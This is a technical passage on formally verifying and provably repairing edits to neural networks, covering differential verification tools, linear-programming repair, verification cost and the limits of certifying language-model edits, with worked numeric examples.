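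Suppose a network computes f(x) = w·ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 5, and an edit changes w from 1.00 to 1.02. A verifier that bounds each network's output separately finds that the old output lies between 0 and 5 and the new one between 0 and 5.1. From these ranges alone, the new output minus the old could be anywhere from 0 − 5 = −5 to 5.1 − 0 = 5.1. Those extremes would require x to be 5 in one network and 0 in the other, but both receive the same x. A verifier that tracks the difference directly computes it as 0.02·ReLU(x), which lies between 0 and 0.1.

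Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, apply this idea layer by layer. If y and y′ are the activations that enter a layer in the old and new networks, and W and W′ are its weights, then

W′y′ − Wy = W′(y′ − y) + (W′ − W)y.

The term W′(y′ − y) carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W′ − W)y adds whatever the edit changed in this layer. A ReLU then passes the difference through if its input is positive in both networks and removes it if its input is negative in both. If the program can't establish that one case applies throughout the region, it uses a range wide enough to cover every possible case. If the final range is too wide to prove anything, the program splits the region and repeats the analysis on each piece.

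Paulsen and colleagues tested 49 small networks after cutting their weights from 32 bits to 16. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 bounds on how much the output could change, and no other tool proved more than 413. For 42 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each, ReluDiff proved all 42 bounds in 47 seconds, while an earlier tool proved 34 in over six hours. The earlier tools couldn't prove that a network gives the same output as an exact copy of itself. On a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden units, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 bounds in the 30 minutes allowed for each when every pixel could vary by three shades.

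*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeryDiff, which keeps better track of how the values in both networks depend on the same inputs. On digit classifiers with some weights removed, it proved 352 bounds, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to bound the difference between a network and a polynomial approximation of it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses the same representation as VeryDiff to study how a network's output responds to small changes in its input.

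A small difference in output can still change the answer. If a classifier scores two classes 0.50 and 0.49, shifting each score by 0.01 can reverse their order. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences didn't help them prove that two classifiers always choose the same class. Over a large region that claim is usually false, because removing weights changes some answers. They therefore propose a weaker rule, under which the new network must agree whenever the old one's confidence is above a threshold, such as 90%. On networks that sort particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 such claims and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Such a proof rules out negative flips only for inputs that are inside the region and that the old network classifies with confidence above the threshold.

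### Repairing one layer with a guarantee

Differential verification checks a finished edit. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, instead compute an edit that is guaranteed to satisfy a given rule. They reduce the task to a linear program, the same type of optimisation problem Barry solved to repair Qwen.

A weight in a ReLU network affects both how large a unit's value is and which inputs switch the unit on, which makes such a proof difficult. For example, in a network that computes −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) for positive x, the second unit switches on at x = 1. Doubling that unit's incoming weight gives ReLU(2x − 1), which switches on at x = 0.5, so the output doesn't change in proportion to the weight.

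Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by keeping two copies of the weights. The activation copy determines which units are on, and the repair does not change it. The value copy calculates the output using those on/off settings. Editing one layer of the value copy therefore changes the output in exact proportion to the edit.

Suppose the output has to lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is now −0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is now −1. If a and b are the changes to the two units' incoming weights, the requirements are

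−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5a ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b ≤ 0.

A standard solver finds the smallest total change, a = 0.6 and b ≈ 1.13.

The repaired network is certain to meet the requirements at every listed input, and no smaller change to that layer of the value copy would meet them. If no change to the layer can meet them, the method proves that. The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, because a ReLU network is linear in each region between the places where units switch on or off. If a requirement of this kind holds at the corners of such a region, it holds everywhere inside it.

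| Network | Inputs covered by the guarantee | Time | Accuracy lost on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier, 727,626 weights | 752 difficult photographs | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 points |
| Digit classifier, 88,010 weights | 100 images with any amount of fog, from none to a fixed maximum | 10 min 56 s | 2.4 points |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,350 weights | Ten flat slices through a region where the network broke a safety rule | 21 s | None on 5,466 test inputs |

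Fine-tuning on the same 752 photographs lowered accuracy by at least 13.4 points. The aircraft repair covers only two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional safety rule, because the program that finds the corners could handle only two dimensions on a network of that size.

The method therefore guarantees precision only on the listed inputs. The last column is only an ordinary test result. Fu and Li (2021) object in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that such repairs can alter the output anywhere and that they introduce sudden jumps. In the example above, the repaired output jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1 because the two linear pieces no longer meet.

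Later work has aimed for wider coverage. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) repair classifiers that treat individuals differently because of a sensitive attribute. In their best case, the repair carried over to 93.16% of the input space.

### Why the cost grows so fast

If some inputs in a region switch a unit on and others leave it off, an exact verifier may have to consider both cases. With 300 such units, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues proved that checking whether two classifiers always agree is equally hard.

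Practical tools calculate approximate bounds first and split the problem only when those bounds are inconclusive. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's behaviour on two similar inputs. Its method splits on whether the difference between a unit's values on the two inputs is positive or negative. Across 817 problems, this solved more than splitting on whether individual units are on.

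The simplest bounds take little compute but get looser with every layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. If x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2. Adding those two ranges gives −4 to 4, but the true sum is 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. Better methods account for x₁ appearing in both expressions, but they use much more memory.

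Vorobyov and Ilyushin used two graphics processors to bound the output of a network whose main layer has about a billion weights, for inputs that vary by up to 0.01. The network has only one hidden layer, so errors had little chance to build up. They also completed an exact proof for a larger kind of image classifier, a ResNet trained on 100 classes. The annual verification competition gives a sense of normal running times. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a limit of six hours for each set of problems, or about 3.6 minutes per problem in a set of 100.

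Exact proofs about transformers become impractical while the models are still tiny. Uddin and colleagues timed a solver on simplified transformers that replace softmax, the function that normally sets attention weights, with on-off gates. Each proof covers every possible sequence of tokens, with or without a little noise added to the numbers that represent the tokens.

| Numbers per token | Attention heads | Tokens | Without noise | With noise up to 0.005 |
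|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 | 1 | 6 | 40 s | 230 s |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 31 s | over 300 s |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 120 s | over 300 s |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | over 300 s | over 300 s |

Researchers proved that an edit to a model with eight numbers per token and two attention heads removed one skill and preserved another. The proof also showed that the edit lowered the maximum noise the preserved skill could tolerate from 0.034 to 0.013, a side effect that an accuracy score would miss.

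Approximate bounds extended the proofs of both removal and preservation to a standard two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per token, for noise up to about 0.008. Replacing a single token moves its representation about 324 times as far as the largest noise covered, so a proof about noise around one prompt does not cover the same prompt with one word changed. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies related methods at the scale of GPT-2, again for small neighbourhoods of inputs, but it certifies explanations of what parts of a model do, not the effects of an edit.

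### "Unrelated behaviour" has no formal definition over text

For language models, the main obstacle to such a proof is describing the set of prompts it must cover, which faster computers would not solve. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof over so many inputs is feasible only if the set has a compact formal description, such as all strings that match a pattern. The set of all prompts unrelated to an edit has no such description.

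An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should change the model's answer about which river is nearest, but not its answer about who designed the tower. A formal rule would have to make the same distinction for every other text, including old guidebooks, novels set in Seattle and questions that mention the tower only in passing. Using the old model as the specification removes the need to define correct answers, but someone still has to define which answers should stay the same.

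Uddin and colleagues could prove that a skill had been removed because the skills they studied had exact definitions, such as detecting whether a sequence contains more opening quotation marks than closing ones. They acknowledge that real harmful abilities often lack exact definitions. For example, people disagree about whether a given answer helps someone build a weapon, and no program settles the question for every possible answer.

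Certificates for larger language models are therefore narrower. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of a transformer with a simplified version and records the approximation error along with hashes of the files. A theorem checked in the proof assistant Lean combines the errors of separate blocks into one bound, if no block amplifies a difference by more than a known factor. The method works on TinyLlama, but Uddin and colleagues point out that its measurements come from a finite set of prompts. The measurements also cover only how far the outputs moved, not whether the model lost an ability.

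### Parts that are inactive by construction

Another way to get a guarantee is to design the edit so that it can't act on certain inputs. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, adds a small patch network beside the original. In one example, a network's output must stay between 0 and 2, but it is 2.6 at the input (0.9, 0.9). This input lies in a region where the network is linear, so REASSURE finds a linear correction for the whole region, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which lowers the output at that input to 1.7.

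A second set of ReLU units acts as a switch. Its output is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 across a narrow border, so the network's output doesn't jump at the edge. Beyond the border, the patch adds exactly zero and leaves the original output unchanged, regardless of the network's size. The correction can be crude inside the region, where *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) found that REASSURE made robot controllers perform significantly worse.

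The gated components that Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote for language models rely on the same principle, as does leaving an adapter unloaded. These guarantees depend less on number precision than most, because adding an exact zero involves no rounding. But a gated component's output must be finite, because computers don't treat zero times infinity as zero. The rest of the model must also use the same number format and add its numbers in the same order as before.

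Proofs about bounds need more care, because they usually describe exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Uddin and colleagues built a claim that their solver proved but the running program violated by about 10⁻¹⁶. They therefore prove most of their exact results with a safety margin larger than the possible rounding error, which is around 10⁻¹³ for their small models. Larger models would need wider margins. *TAO* (2025) ran models including Qwen3-8B on different hardware and found typical discrepancies of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ in single operations.

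The assumption about the trigger is harder to prove. If a gate inside the model depends on activations, proving that it stays shut for a set of prompts requires verifying every layer that feeds it, which brings back the problem of scale. Ordinary code outside the model can make the decision instead, for example by loading a component only when a prompt matches a fixed pattern. The set of prompts that don't match is then exactly defined, and anyone can check that the component never runs on them. This check doesn't cover the prompts that do match, for which the component could still give a wrong answer.
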